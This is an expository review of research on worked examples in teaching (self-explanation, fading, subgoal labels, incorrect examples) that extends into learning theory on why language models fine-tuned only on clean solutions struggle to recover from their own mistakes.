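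This also affected how the students used the examples later. Both groups often turned back to them while solving problems, but the weaker solvers reread an average of 13 lines each time, apparently looking for an equation to copy, while the better solvers read one or two lines to check something specific.

Both groups could state Newton's laws equally well beforehand, so the better solvers did not fill the gaps simply because they had memorised more of the chapter. The groups could still have differed in other ways, such as mathematical skill. The study had only eight students and grouped them by their final scores, so it can't show that explaining the examples caused the better results.

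After every line, the researchers also invited students to explain what they understood. In Ericsson and Simon's terms, this is a Level 3 request, which can change how people think. The recordings therefore don't show what the students would have done reading silently.

Chi and colleagues call these comments self-explanations. *The content of physics self explanations* defines a self-explanation as a comment that adds relevant information to what a line of the example states, and identifies deduction from existing knowledge as one of its two main sources. So a student has to notice a gap and know enough to work out what belongs there, and the weaker solvers often didn't notice the gaps.

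### Asking for explanations

A teacher can try to make students notice gaps by adding a self-explanation prompt, such as "Why is the knot the body here, and not the block?" Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) summarises a 2018 meta-analysis of such prompts by Bisra and colleagues. The average effect was g = 0.79 when students read a text, 0.48 when they solved problems and 0.36 when they studied worked examples.

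The kind of prompt seemed to matter too. Prompts to justify something had an average effect of 0.42 across 20 studies. Metacognitive prompts, which ask students to think about their own thinking, averaged 0.19, but only three studies tested them. The low average is discouraging because the weaker physics students' main trouble was not realising they were confused.

In their meta-analysis, Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples with self-explanation prompts had smaller effects than worked examples without them. This does not directly contradict Bisra's result, because the comparison draws on different studies, which may also have differed in their students, tests or time limits. Still, students must spend time answering a prompt, and may answer it wrongly. Together, the two analyses give little reason to add prompts to every example.

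An author could also write the explanations into the solution. In Chi and colleagues' study, the better solvers did the work of explaining and also gained extra information, so either could have helped them. LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* tried to separate the two, and its preliminary results suggested that explanations from the instructor were less effective than students' own. If that holds up, an author who spells out every reason may take away some of the work that helps readers learn, though leaving reasons out helps only readers who can work them out themselves.

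Bichler and colleagues tested whether worked examples help students by improving their explanations. They analysed data from 115 university students who worked on six statistics problems with no single correct procedure. The researchers had randomly assigned 57 students to receive worked examples and 58 to work without them. All students had to justify their answers in writing, and raters judged whether they had used the facts of each case to support their claims.

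Better explanations accounted for part of the benefit of worked examples, mainly among students with less prior knowledge or less working-memory capacity. Bichler and colleagues had earlier used the same procedure and found that examples improved learning, but they did not find this link with explanations. They suggested that students had instead learned a strategy for breaking a messy problem into manageable parts. A worked example may therefore be useful even if it doesn't lead the reader to explain anything well.

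### Removing steps one at a time

In fading, beginners first get full solutions. Each new example then leaves out one more step, which the learner has to supply.

In the earlier fence problem, for example, the learner first reads the full solution for 40 metres of fence, which gives a formula for the area, differentiates it and sets the derivative to zero. The next example uses 60 metres and stops at the derivative, 30 − 2x, so the learner has to find x = 15. The third uses 80 metres and gives only the area, 40x − x². The learner then solves the whole problem for 100 metres.

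This is backward fading, because the last step disappears first. In forward fading the first step disappears first, so the learner would have to start by writing the formula for the area. Renkl, Atkinson and colleagues tested both orders in *From Example Study to Problem Solving* (2002). They found that fading led to better results on similar problems than the usual pairing of a complete example with a complete problem, and that backward fading worked better than forward fading.

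In the fence problem, backward fading leaves the hardest decision, how to turn the question into a formula, until the learner has practised all the later steps. That order may not always matter. In a 2004 follow-up, Renkl, Atkinson and a colleague found that students learned most about the principles behind the steps they had to supply, wherever those steps came in the solution. A teacher might therefore do better to remove whichever step the class needs to practise.

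*Expertise reversal effect*, an encyclopedia article, distinguishes fixed fading, which removes steps from a worked example on a schedule, from adaptive fading, which removes a step once the learner shows that they understand it.

### When extra detail gets in the way

Kalyuga and colleagues (2001) gave some apprentices in mechanical trades a series of worked examples to study and gave others problems to solve. Among inexperienced apprentices, those who had studied examples performed better on a later test and reported lower mental load. Among apprentices with more experience in the subject, those who had solved problems did better. This is the expertise reversal effect, which Hellmann and Nückles used to explain their trainees' misjudgments.

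The usual explanation again involves working memory. A learner who already has a suitable schema doesn't need the example to guide the next step. If the solution spells out that step anyway, the learner has to use attention to read the explanation and match it to what they already know.

Kalyuga, in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, describes the effect in terms of what a learner already knows about the particular subject. An apprentice can have enough "expertise" in this narrow sense to no longer need an example, without being an expert in the way a senior surgeon or research mathematician is.

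*Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* describes a series of studies in which readers with little background knowledge understood a topic better from a more detailed text, while knowledgeable readers understood it better from a less detailed one. In another study, Leung, Low and Sweller found that adding long verbal explanations to a mathematical equation did not improve learning for advanced students, who could already understand the equation by itself.

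The most recent meta-analysis, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod (2025), covers 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports the main results as d, an effect size on much the same scale as g. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support (d = 0.505), while those with more prior knowledge did better with less (d = 0.428). The reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and there were few studies of primary schools.

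On average, extra support harms advanced learners nearly as much as it helps novices. But the harm seems less reliable, because it doesn't appear in some subjects. *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy* cites studies of legal and medical cases in which examples helped both novices and advanced learners. Reasoning about such cases has fewer fixed rules and may take longer to learn, so even advanced students may have something to gain from an example. A 2023 review, *Two types of redundancy in multimedia learning*, concluded from only four studies that repeating content hinders learners who know the subject well.

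The effect of worked examples may also vary within mathematics. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* mentions a study in which worked examples especially helped students with more prior knowledge learn mathematical argument. Writing a proof is less routine than solving a linear equation, so detailed proofs may still help students long after they no longer need worked examples in basic algebra.

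### Which gaps cause trouble

The effect of a gap in a worked solution therefore depends on whether the reader can fill it. The clean solution to 1/x + 1/y = 1/6 does not mention multiplying by 6xy. A student who is comfortable with algebra can restore that step in a few seconds and may learn something by doing so. Students who aren't will get stuck on the first line, though they will know where they got stuck.

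The missing argument about negative factors is more dangerous because the list of nine pairs looks complete without it. Even a strong student who could easily supply the argument if asked may never wonder why the negative divisors of 36 don't count.

An author deciding what to cut therefore has to predict both what readers can work out and what they will notice is missing. Trainee teachers in the judgment studies missed the benefit of extra help, so there is little reason to trust those predictions. The author also has to choose one level of detail for every reader, while a teacher who uses fading can change it as each student learns.

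## Classroom and laboratory experiments: adding goals, reasons and mistakes to worked examples

An author could expand the clean solution to 1/x + 1/y = 1/6 by restoring the missing algebra. The author could also explain what each group of steps is for, why an expert would choose it, or where a solver is likely to go wrong. Researchers have tested these additions mostly to find out whether students can then solve new problems, an ability psychologists call transfer.

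### Naming the goal of each group of steps

A subgoal label is a short heading in a worked solution that names what a group of steps achieves. With labels, the solution might read:

> *Clear the fractions:* multiplying both sides by 6xy gives 6y + 6x = xy.
>
> *Turn the equation into a product:* rearranging gives xy − 6x − 6y = 0, and adding 36 to both sides gives (x − 6)(y − 6) = 36.
>
> *List every possible pair of factors:* each factor is at least −5, so two negative factors multiply to at most 25. Both factors must therefore be positive, and 36 has nine positive divisors, so there are nine pairs.
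>
> *Recover x and y:* adding 6 to each factor gives (7, 42), (8, 24) and the other seven pairs.

The labels matter most when the next problem needs different steps. To solve 2/x + 3/y = 1 in positive integers, a student has to multiply by xy, rearrange to xy − 3x − 2y = 0 and add 6 to get (x − 2)(y − 3) = 6. A student who memorised "subtract 6 from each and put 36 on the right" will get stuck, but one who learned to look for a product will know which part of the method to change. However, a label such as "turn the equation into a product" still leaves out the cue that made an expert think this was possible.

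*Easy as 1, 2, 3! Really?* (Georgia Tech, 2018) gives a simpler example from Lauren Margulieux, who studies subgoal learning. The equations 2x − 4 = 4x + 8 and 6x − 15 = 3x/4 + 2x have the same two subgoals, isolating the variable and simplifying. But a student who has memorised the steps for the first equation will probably fail on the second.

Catrambone (1994), in *Improving examples to improve transfer to novel problems*, tested the idea on students who had never taken a probability course. In one of the examples they studied, scientists take turns in alphabetical order, each choosing one of 11 computers at random. The problem is to find the probability that the first three scientists get the computers with the lowest, second lowest and third lowest serial numbers, respectively. One group saw a solution that put 11 and 3 into a formula and explained what the numbers meant. The other group's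 solution also gave the formula, but then worked out each scientist's chance on a separate, labelled line (1/11, 1/10 and 1/9) and multiplied the three to get the same answer, 1/990.

Some of the test problems needed a different numerator. If the 7 tallest pupils are to get the 7 coat hooks nearest the door, out of 17, in any order, the product begins 7/17 × 6/16 instead of 1/17 × 1/16. Other problems reversed the roles of people and objects. In one, a manager took each new chair in turn and picked a secretary at random to receive it, so the denominator had to come from the number of people, not objects. Catrambone ran the experiment with 66 students and two examples, then again with 78 students and three examples.

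| Part of the answer | Formula, first experiment | Separate lines, first experiment | Formula, second experiment | Separate lines, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denominator, same kind of problem as the examples | 94% | 89% | 90% | 95% |
| Denominator, roles reversed | 23% | 34% | 22% | 42% |
| Numerator, order doesn't matter | 13% | 40% | 0% | 29% |
| Numerator, order doesn't matter and roles reversed | 10% | 43% | 0% | 32% |
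| Denominator, order doesn't matter and roles reversed | 23% | 20% | 30% | 32% |

The separate lines clearly helped students change the numerator, though most still got it wrong. The lines did not reliably help when the roles were reversed, where even the 20-point difference in the second experiment just missed statistical significance. Catrambone suggests that the examples had taught students to expect objects in the denominator, and that this expectation overrode what they had learned about the subgoal.

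The separate lines named a goal but also showed a second method that is easier to adapt than the formula. Catrambone's third experiment is more convincing because all 62 students learned to use the same equation. In one example, Mary can rebuild a carburetor in 3 hours and Mike in 4, and Mike works half an hour longer than Mary. The equation for Mary's time, t, is (1/3)t + (1/4)(t + 1/2) = 1, which gives an hour and a half. Some students also saw lines such as "1/3 = Mary's rate", others saw similar lines for the times, and a third group saw both.

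All three groups did well on a problem of the same kind. The next problem asked for a rate instead: how fast does Connie work if Barbara is twice as fast and they finish a job together in 6 hours? Of the students who had seen the rate lines, 90% wrote the first worker's rate correctly, compared with 60% of those who had seen only the time lines. The time group did better on the times, with 100% correct compared with 62% in the rate group. Students tended to have trouble with whichever quantity the examples had not set apart.

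### Labels in programming courses

Programming seems well suited to labels because a beginner can read code line by line without seeing what each part is for. Most early trials were laboratory sessions of about an hour, but Margulieux, Morrison and Decker (2020), in *Reducing withdrawal and failure rates in introductory programming*, gave students labelled examples in an introductory course. These students did better on the first assessments and were less likely to fail or drop the course, but they did no better on exams on average. If the labels helped struggling students stay enrolled, those students' marks may have lowered the group's exam average and hidden some of the benefit.

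Students could also write the labels themselves, which would make them think about what the steps are for. Morrison, Margulieux and Guzdial (2015), in *Subgoals, Context, and Worked Examples in Learning Computing Problem Solving*, compared this with giving students the labels and found that the better approach depended on other features of the lesson. Students who were given labels did not show the gains the researchers expected from earlier studies. The researchers suggest that programming may make different demands on learners than mathematics or science.

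Margulieux and Catrambone (2019) later found that students who explained the subgoals for themselves did best when they received either hints or a correct explanation afterwards, but not both. A reader working alone from a printed solution usually gets neither, so labels from the author are probably safer.

### Explaining why an expert takes each step

A label such as "turn the equation into a product" gives the purpose of some steps but not the reason they are the right ones. In *Process-Oriented Worked Examples*, Van Gog, Paas and van Merriënboer (2004) proposed adding the principle that justifies a step (the "why") and the strategy an expert uses to choose it (the "how").

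In *Effects of Process-Oriented Worked Examples on Troubleshooting Transfer Performance*, Van Gog, Paas and Van Merriënboer (2006) compared four versions of troubleshooting training. The 61 vocational students, all male and about 17 years old, had learned the basics of electrical circuits but had never looked for faults. They either repaired six simulated circuits themselves or studied worked solutions, with or without extra information that included principles for locating faults. One principle was that if there is no current anywhere in the circuit, the break must be outside the branches.

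Students who had studied the worked solutions did better than those who had solved the problems. On circuits like those in the training, they averaged 2.11 out of a possible 3.33, compared with 1.68. On less familiar circuits, the averages were 1.30 and 1.08 out of 2. The extra information did not significantly improve scores, but students who received it reported more effort, both during training (5.53 versus 4.66 on a nine-point scale) and during the test.

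Van Gog and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the students had to switch between a circuit diagram and a long text, which takes attention. The other is that the principles may have been too much for beginners to absorb along with everything else. With only 14 to 16 students in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

The extra information included a step to measure again after every repair, the kind of check that clean solutions leave out. This should have helped on two of the test circuits, because each had two faults and a student who stopped after the first repair would miss the second fault. But the scores combine both faults, so they don't show whether students used the check.

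A follow-up tested whether the reasons help at first and then get in the way. Van Gog (2006), in *Uncovering the problem-solving process to design effective worked examples*, describes two rounds of training, each with four examples followed by four test problems. Some students had examples with reasons in both rounds, some had plain solutions in both, and the others switched after the first round. The main result was efficiency, which combines a student's score with the effort they reported during the test. The usual formula is

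E = (z_score − z_effort) / √2,

where each z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. A group can therefore become more efficient without getting any more answers right, if its members find the test easier.

On the first test, students who had seen the reasons were more efficient. On the second, those who had continued with the reasons were less efficient than those who had continued with plain solutions. The reasons helped at first but became redundant after only a few examples, which resembles the expertise reversal effect.

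The experiment in *Effects of studying sequences of process-oriented and product-oriented worked examples* (van Gog, Paas and van Merriënboer, 2008) only partly confirmed the researchers' hypothesis, though they report it as confirmed. They had expected the best results from students who saw reasons first and plain solutions second. On the second test, however, this group was not significantly more efficient than students who saw plain solutions in both rounds, so any lasting benefit from the early reasons was too small for the experiment to detect.

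Reasons may be more useful when students can't work them out from general principles. In *Enhancing Teaching Strategies through Cognitive Load Theory*, Sozio, Agostinho and colleagues (2024) had 85 trainee teachers watch two recorded lessons and learn to judge, on a scale from one to five, whether the class was having a sustained, two-way discussion of the lesson's ideas. Trainees who saw each rating with a justification did best on the later test, followed by those who saw only the ratings, then those who had no guidance. Beginners can learn very little from seeing a rating of "four" without a reason, whereas students who see an electrical repair can at least try to explain it using Ohm's law.

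An author who wants to include reasons also has to get them from the expert. In the same research programme, Van Gog compared several ways of doing this and found that people reported more of the "why" and "how" while thinking aloud than when recalling their work afterwards. Replaying their eye movements and mouse clicks helped them recall more about their strategies.

### Showing mistakes

An incorrect example is a solution containing a mistake that the student usually has to find, explain or correct. Teachers sometimes worry that beginners will remember and copy the mistake, and developers who train language models on mistakes and their corrections have to consider a similar risk.

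*The effect of worked examples on student learning* draws on two theories of why mistakes might help. According to Ohlsson, explaining an error draws attention to the features of the problem that make the solution wrong. A student who extends (xy)² = x²y² to sums would have to notice that the rule depends on multiplication. Siegler argues that people keep several methods for the same kind of problem, good and bad, and use them at different times. Learning the right method doesn't remove the wrong one, so a student may also need a reason to stop using the wrong one.

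Große and Renkl (2007) used probability problems to compare studying correct solutions alone with studying a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. The mixture improved transfer to less familiar problems for students who already knew more about the subject, while those who knew less did better with correct solutions alone. Marking the errors helped the less knowledgeable students but made little difference to the others, who could presumably find the errors themselves.

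The earlier mistake was to list only nine pairs when the question asks for all integer solutions. If the mistake is unmarked, the reader has to notice that some solutions are missing, and a beginner may not. A marked version might highlight the words "positive divisors" and have the reader explain why they are a mistake here.

Younger pupils can benefit too. In *The Effectiveness Of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples*, Durkin (2009) randomly assigned 74 fourth and fifth graders to compare either a correct and an incorrect example or two correct examples, all about the size of decimals. A typical mistake is to think that 0.25 is larger than 0.7 because 25 is larger than 7. The pupils who saw mistakes learned more of the correct procedures and remembered key concepts better. Durkin and Rittle-Johnson published the experiment in 2012 and reported similar benefits for pupils with more and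 less prior knowledge.

That seems to conflict with Große and Renkl's result. Perhaps comparing the wrong answer directly with a right one made the mistake easier for beginners to understand, or perhaps a mistake about decimals is easier to see than one in a probability calculation. In a later dissertation, *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude* (2012), Durkin still considered it unclear who learns best from incorrect examples and thought they might overwhelm pupils with little prior knowledge.

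In some experiments, the benefit of studying mistakes appeared only on a delayed test. In *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*, Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2014) had 208 middle school students learn about decimals on a computer. They asked some students to find, explain and correct a fictional student's errors, and the rest to solve matching problems with feedback. The groups did about equally well on a test straight after the lessons, but the students who had worked on errors did better on a delayed test. McLaren, Adams and Mayer (2015) found the same pattern among 390 students, with the second test a week after the first.

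*To err is human, to explain and correct is divine* also reports a delayed advantage, in an experiment with more than 100 students per condition. It appears to be an earlier account of the same 208 students, so it should not count as separate confirmation. According to The Learning Scientists' *Learning Math from Errors*, students of varying ability benefited, but those who worked on errors liked the lesson less.

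The comparison group in these computer lessons solved problems, whereas both of Durkin's groups studied examples. We therefore can't conclude from the computer lessons that studying errors helps more than studying correct solutions, and part of their benefit could be the ordinary worked-example effect. In algebra, students who studied incorrect examples have sometimes done no better than those who studied correct ones, although both groups solved equations better than students who did practice problems.

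### Watching someone struggle and improve

A mistake in a printed example is usually isolated, but learners can also watch someone make mistakes and gradually improve. Psychologists call that person a coping model, and they call someone who makes no mistakes from the start a mastery model. Schunk, Hanson and Cox (1987), in *Peer-Model Attributes and Children's Achievement Behaviors*, showed both kinds of model to children who were behind in mathematics and could solve almost none of the fraction problems on the test.

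The children watched a 45-minute video in which a teacher explained how to add and subtract fractions and another child then solved problems at the board. In the faultless version, the child got everything right and said things like "I'm good at these." In the struggling version, the child hesitated, doubted their ability and at first made errors such as 1/4 + 2/4 = 3/8. The teacher then asked questions such as "What do you do when the denominators are the same?" Gradually the child began to talk about paying attention and trying hard, made fewer mistakes and ended up performing as well as the child in the faultless version.

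After the video, all 80 children had the same six training sessions. On the 31-problem test that followed, those who had watched someone struggle solved an average of 13.8 problems, while the others solved 8.6. They were also more confident and had completed about 186 practice problems, compared with 159 for the others.

The benefit may not have come from seeing mistakes and corrections. In a second experiment with another 80 children, some watched three children instead of one. Those who watched a single faultless child again scored only 7.3, but those who watched three faultless children scored 12.3, about the same as those who watched a single struggling child (12.7). Schunk and colleagues think that children gain confidence when they see themselves as similar to the person on the video, but say the talk of concentrating and working hard may also have helped.

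The results may not apply to stronger students, who could take another child's struggle as a sign that the work is hard. Even among weaker students, a 1985 experiment by Schunk and Hanson found no difference between the two kinds of model for subtraction, where the children had already had some success. The teacher's questions also helped the struggling child in the fractions video recover by pointing to what had gone wrong.

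### Whether learners get better at finding errors

Most of these experiments measured how well learners solved problems or remembered concepts afterwards. Those scores can improve because students make fewer mistakes, so they are weak evidence of whether students would notice a mistake and recover from it. In *Self-Regulated Learning with Case-Based Worked Examples*, Kopp, Stark and colleagues gave 30 medical students examples with errors and 31 others correct examples. They then assessed the students' knowledge with multiple-choice questions, short problems about key features of a case and longer diagnostic tasks, none of which separates finding an error from knowing the right diagnosis.

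In the decimal lessons, students who had worked on errors were also better at judging whether their own test answers were correct, which is part of checking. But a student can correctly suspect that an answer is wrong without knowing which step is wrong or how to fix it.

Beege, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples*, measured how accurately 128 students found and corrected errors, which either broke the rules of the programming language or were mistakes in the program's logic. They treated this accuracy as a possible explanation for how much students learned from the examples, not as a skill the lesson was meant to improve.

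A direct test would give students new solutions, some correct and some not, without telling them which are correct. Researchers would have to count false alarms as well as errors found, because a student who marks every line as wrong will catch every mistake. To test whether students can recover from a mistake, researchers could give them a half-finished solution that has already gone wrong and see whether they go back and try something else.

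## Theory: what a model can learn by imitating a clean solution

A language model, like a student, can make a mistake halfway through a problem. If developers fine-tuned it only on clean solutions, none of those examples showed how to continue after a mistake. Theorists who study this problem have borrowed much of their mathematics from work on robots and self-driving cars.

### What the training objective covers

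Supervised fine-tuning maximises the log-probability of each token of the expert's solution, given the problem and the expert's earlier tokens. The model predicts the tenth token from the problem and the expert's first nine tokens, even if it would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. When the model later solves a problem alone, it has to continue from its own tokens, including any mistakes.

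Suppose a model working on 1/x + 1/y = 1/6 writes (x − 6)(y − 6) = 6 instead of 36. In the clean solutions it was trained on, the next line lists the divisors of the number on the right and adds the constant back. Following that pattern gives (7, 12), (8, 9), (9, 8) and (12, 7), none of which satisfies the original equation. None of the training solutions contains a wrong equation followed by a check that exposes it.

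The objective doesn't measure what the model does after a mistake, so that behaviour, including any checking, depends on the model's earlier training and on how it generalises.

### Why errors compound

Imitation learning means training a system to copy an expert's decisions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how badly it can go wrong on long tasks. Suppose a task has T steps, a wrong step costs at most 1, and the learner makes mistakes at a rate of ε when it starts each step from a situation the expert reached. Then

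learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε.

The square comes from multiplying two things that grow with the length of the task. A longer task gives the learner more chances to make its first mistake, and it also leaves more steps for that mistake to spoil. After the first mistake, the learner may be in a situation the expert never reached, where a low ε guarantees nothing. If the first mistake comes at step t with a probability of about ε and ruins everything from there on, the expected number of wrong steps is roughly

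ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

If a model has a 2% chance of error at each step and every step after its first mistake is also wrong, a 10-step task would have about one wrong step on average, and a 50-step task about 19. If each mistake affected only its own step, the averages would be 0.2 and 1.

Something like this worst case happens in practice. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes a program that learned to steer in a racing game by copying a person. It predicted the person's steering well, even on images it had not trained on, yet it drove off the road three or four times a lap. More recordings didn't fix this. A small steering error took the car towards the edge of the road, where the person had rarely driven, and the program then steered even worse.

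Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, propose a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The learner drives, and the expert records what they would have done at each moment. Developers add these corrections to the training data, retrain the learner and repeat. In the racing game, this soon brought failures close to zero.

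With corrections like these, the extra loss is at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches. The number u is the most that one wrong move can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows in proportion to T. If a single mistake can ruin the whole task, u can be as large as T, and the extra loss can again grow with the square of T.

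For worked solutions, the equivalent would be an expert reading the model's own attempts and writing the best next line at each point, such as "the right-hand side should be 36". A teacher does something similar when marking homework. Bagnell also points out that T stands for how long a mistake can keep causing problems. A wrong constant in a proof can affect every later line, while a clumsy sentence may affect none of them.

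### When the square disappears

The T² bound takes the learner's error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead ask how many demonstrations a learner needs, and find that the square is often avoidable. They assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the learner uses the same parameters at every step, and that some setting of those parameters would reproduce the expert exactly. Language models do use the same parameters throughout. Training with the log loss, as in fine-tuning, then gives an extra cost of at most about

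T × log|Π| / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of different behaviours the learner could represent. The proof limits the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the task. If that is rare enough, the expected cost grows only in proportion to T, even when a departure ruins every step. Foster and colleagues also prove that corrections from the expert can't improve on this in general without further assumptions.

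Foster and colleagues' assumptions fit worked solutions only partly. Human authors solve the same problem in different ways, and when an expert's choices vary, the quadratic dependence on length can return. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) considers learners that can't reproduce the expert exactly. Such a learner must make some mistakes, and it has to try the task itself to find out which ones are serious. In Foster and colleagues' small experiments with language generation, length made little difference to performance, although the results were less clear-cut than in their other tests.

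The two theories are compatible. Enough clean demonstrations can make a model's mistakes rare, but they don't show it how to repair those that remain. Collections of expert solutions to hard problems can also be small, as Mendes and colleagues' contest set was.

### What catching errors is worth

Suppose a model makes a mistake on 2% of steps, independently, and any uncorrected mistake spoils the solution. Without checking, its chance of getting a 50-step solution right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If it catches and correctly repairs 80% of its mistakes, only 0.4% of steps stay wrong, so its chance rises to 0.996⁵⁰, or about 82%. To do as well without checking, it would have to make only a fifth as many mistakes.

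This assumes that the model never makes a correct step wrong when it tries to repair its work. The last column of the table shows what happens if it makes 1% of its correct steps wrong.

| Steps | No checking | 80% of mistakes repaired | 80% repaired, 1% of correct steps spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 96% | 87% |
| 50 | 36% | 82% | 50% |
| 200 | 2% | 45% | 6% |

If the model turned about 1.6% of its correct steps into wrong ones, checking would do as much harm as good. A model therefore has to learn when to leave a step alone as well as when to change it. Clean solutions show only correct steps being left alone, so a model that copied this perfectly would never raise a false alarm but would also never catch a mistake.

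Real mistakes are not independent. A model may get the same crucial step wrong on every attempt, and some slips don't affect the answer. The percentages only illustrate how much the ability to repair mistakes matters in long solutions.

### Missing steps as a hidden variable

Clean solutions leave out correct reasoning as well as mistakes. We can treat the omitted reasoning as a hidden variable, z:

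p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z), summed over every possible z.

Here x stands for the whole problem and y for what the expert wrote, rather than the two unknowns in the earlier equation. For each piece of reasoning the model might produce, the formula multiplies the chance of producing it by the chance that it leads to the expert's line.

Suppose a model clears the fractions and notices the near-product on 10% of its attempts, and writes the correct factored equation on 90% of those. On its other attempts, it guesses the equation correctly 1% of the time. Its overall chance of writing the correct equation is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 9.9%. When it does write the correct equation, there is a 91% chance (0.09/0.099) that it worked through those two steps first, so the written line is good evidence for the unwritten steps.

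Fine-tuning on the clean solution trains the model to go straight from the problem to the equation, without using that evidence. This raises the 1% but doesn't directly raise the 10%. The model may learn to work out the missing algebra internally, or it may learn a shortcut that happens to fit the training problems, such as squaring the 6.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, try to recover the missing reasoning. Their experts are mostly programs that play simplified poker and other games with hidden information. These programs give the probability of each action but no reasons. The student is Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, which learns in repeated rounds:

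1. The student sees a game position and a rough description of the expert's play, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls". It writes eight possible explanations.
2. The researchers measure how much each explanation helps the student predict the expert's play. The score is log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x), so a positive score means that the explanation helps.
3. They keep up to two explanations with the best positive scores and fine-tune the student to write each one, followed by the expert's actual probabilities. The student also practises writing explanations from the expert's play.

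Yang and colleagues compared LeAct with two other methods. One copies only the expert's actions. In the other, expert iteration, the student reasons without seeing the expert's play and trains on the attempts that came closest to that play. The table shows results on situations outside the training data. For the poker games, the figures measure how far the student's probabilities were from the expert's, so lower is better. The last column shows the average share of blocks that a simulated robot placed correctly.

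| Training | Small poker game, new card ranks | Larger poker game, new positions | Block stacking, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting examples only | 2.462 | 0.0321 | 48% |
| Expert's actions only | 2.110 | 0.0145 | 40% |
| Expert iteration | 2.071 | 0.0053 | 44% |
| LeAct | 0.716 | 0.0019 | 58% |

LeAct did best in all three. In the smallest poker game, where the student could memorise the right play for every position, copying only the actions was enough. Choosing explanations at random instead of by score gave worse results, so the benefit did not come only from writing more text.

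Yang and colleagues first trained the student on reasoning written by a stronger model, because the student couldn't write useful explanations of the games by itself. For block stacking, the expert actions also came from stronger language models, and the researchers selected explanations by whether they led to those actions.

An explanation can help the student without describing how the expert reached the decision. A poker program, for example, calculates its strategy without any reasoning in words. LeAct selects explanations that lead to the expert's choice, so it can supply missing steps and perhaps cues, but this selection doesn't reward restoring a failed attempt.

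The mathematics behind LeAct includes a second factor, which compares how likely the student is to write an explanation with and without seeing the expert's play. Yang and colleagues leave this factor out to simplify the calculation, so an explanation could score well while relying on a choice that makes sense only to someone who already knows the answer. They did check for one simple form of this problem and found that explanations quoting the expert's exact probabilities did not score higher on average.

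### When the writer already knew the answer

Experts who write up a solution usually know how it ends. Suppose one has to factor 3403 and looks for a difference of two squares. On scratch paper, they find that 59², 60² and 61² are larger than 3403 by 78, 197 and 318, none of which is a square. But 62² is larger by 441, which is 21². They then write:

> 3403 = 62² − 21² = 41 × 83.

A model that trains on many solutions like this will learn that the first square mentioned always works. Asked to factor 2881, it might start with 54², which is 35 too large. Because the difference was always a square in the training solutions, the model might write 6² and conclude that 2881 is 48 × 60, which is actually 2880. The expert could name the right square immediately because they had already ruled out the wrong ones, but the model has learned to name one without searching. With the search written out,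 the model could reject 54², try 55² and find 55² − 12² = 43 × 67.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyse the problem with a simpler example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices and their results, without being told beforehand where the prize is, can only pick a box at random. But the opened box contained the prize in every record, so after picking, the model predicts a prize with certainty, when the real chance is 50%.

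Ortega and colleagues call it a self-delusion when a model treats its own choice as evidence about the world. If an expert who knows where the prize is opens box 1, that is evidence that the prize is there, but a model that picks box 1 at random has learned nothing about where the prize is. To avoid the error, the model should update its beliefs on what it finds in the box, not on having chosen that box.

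They also simulated an imitator choosing among five slot machines, after it had learned from an expert who knew which machine was best and chose it 60% of the time. When the imitator treated its own choices as evidence, it settled mostly on the wrong machine in two of three 20-round runs. When it learned only from the payouts, it mostly chose the best machine by the end of all three runs.

Compounding errors can become rare with enough data and a good enough model, but Ortega and colleagues argue that this bias remains if the expert had information that the imitator can't get. Mathematics is usually less extreme. The right square for 2881 follows from the number itself, so a strong enough model could find it without writing down the search. Ortega and colleagues accept that the effect is small when the model's input reveals most of what the expert knew. The danger is greatest when the model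 can't do the missing search without writing it down and its training examples never show the search written out.

One fix is for the expert to say what they would do next at points the model itself has reached, much as in DAgger. Developers can't do this if all they have is finished solutions. Another is contrastive training, which penalises shortcuts as well as rewarding the expert's steps.

### The Diligent Learner

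Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025), in *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, propose a way to learn search from solutions that don't contain any. They call a clean, correct solution a "golden path" and their method the Diligent Learner. It relies on two main assumptions:

- After any correct partial solution, the model can learn to propose a correct next step with at least some fixed probability, γ.
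- After following a wrong path for long enough, the model can learn to recognise that it has failed and to identify the last point from which it could still reach a solution.

They also assume that a checker, which they call a validator, can tell whether a finished solution is correct. The second assumption is plausible because it is often easier to recognise a dead end after reaching it than to predict it.

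One of their examples works like a maze with two entrances, A and B. From either entrance, free passages lead to the far end, sometimes crossing between sides. The only exit is on side A. Following the passages is easy, but to choose the right entrance, the model has to know whether the number of crossings is odd or even. Standard training by small adjustments needs exponentially many steps to learn this kind of rule.

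A model that copies correct paths therefore learns to follow the passages but has to guess which entrance to take. Half the time, it reaches a dead end that none of its training examples visited. Going back and trying the other entrance would solve the maze, but no example shows this. The model would get through ten mazes in a row about once in 1,024 attempts, while a learner that could go back would need at most two tries per maze.

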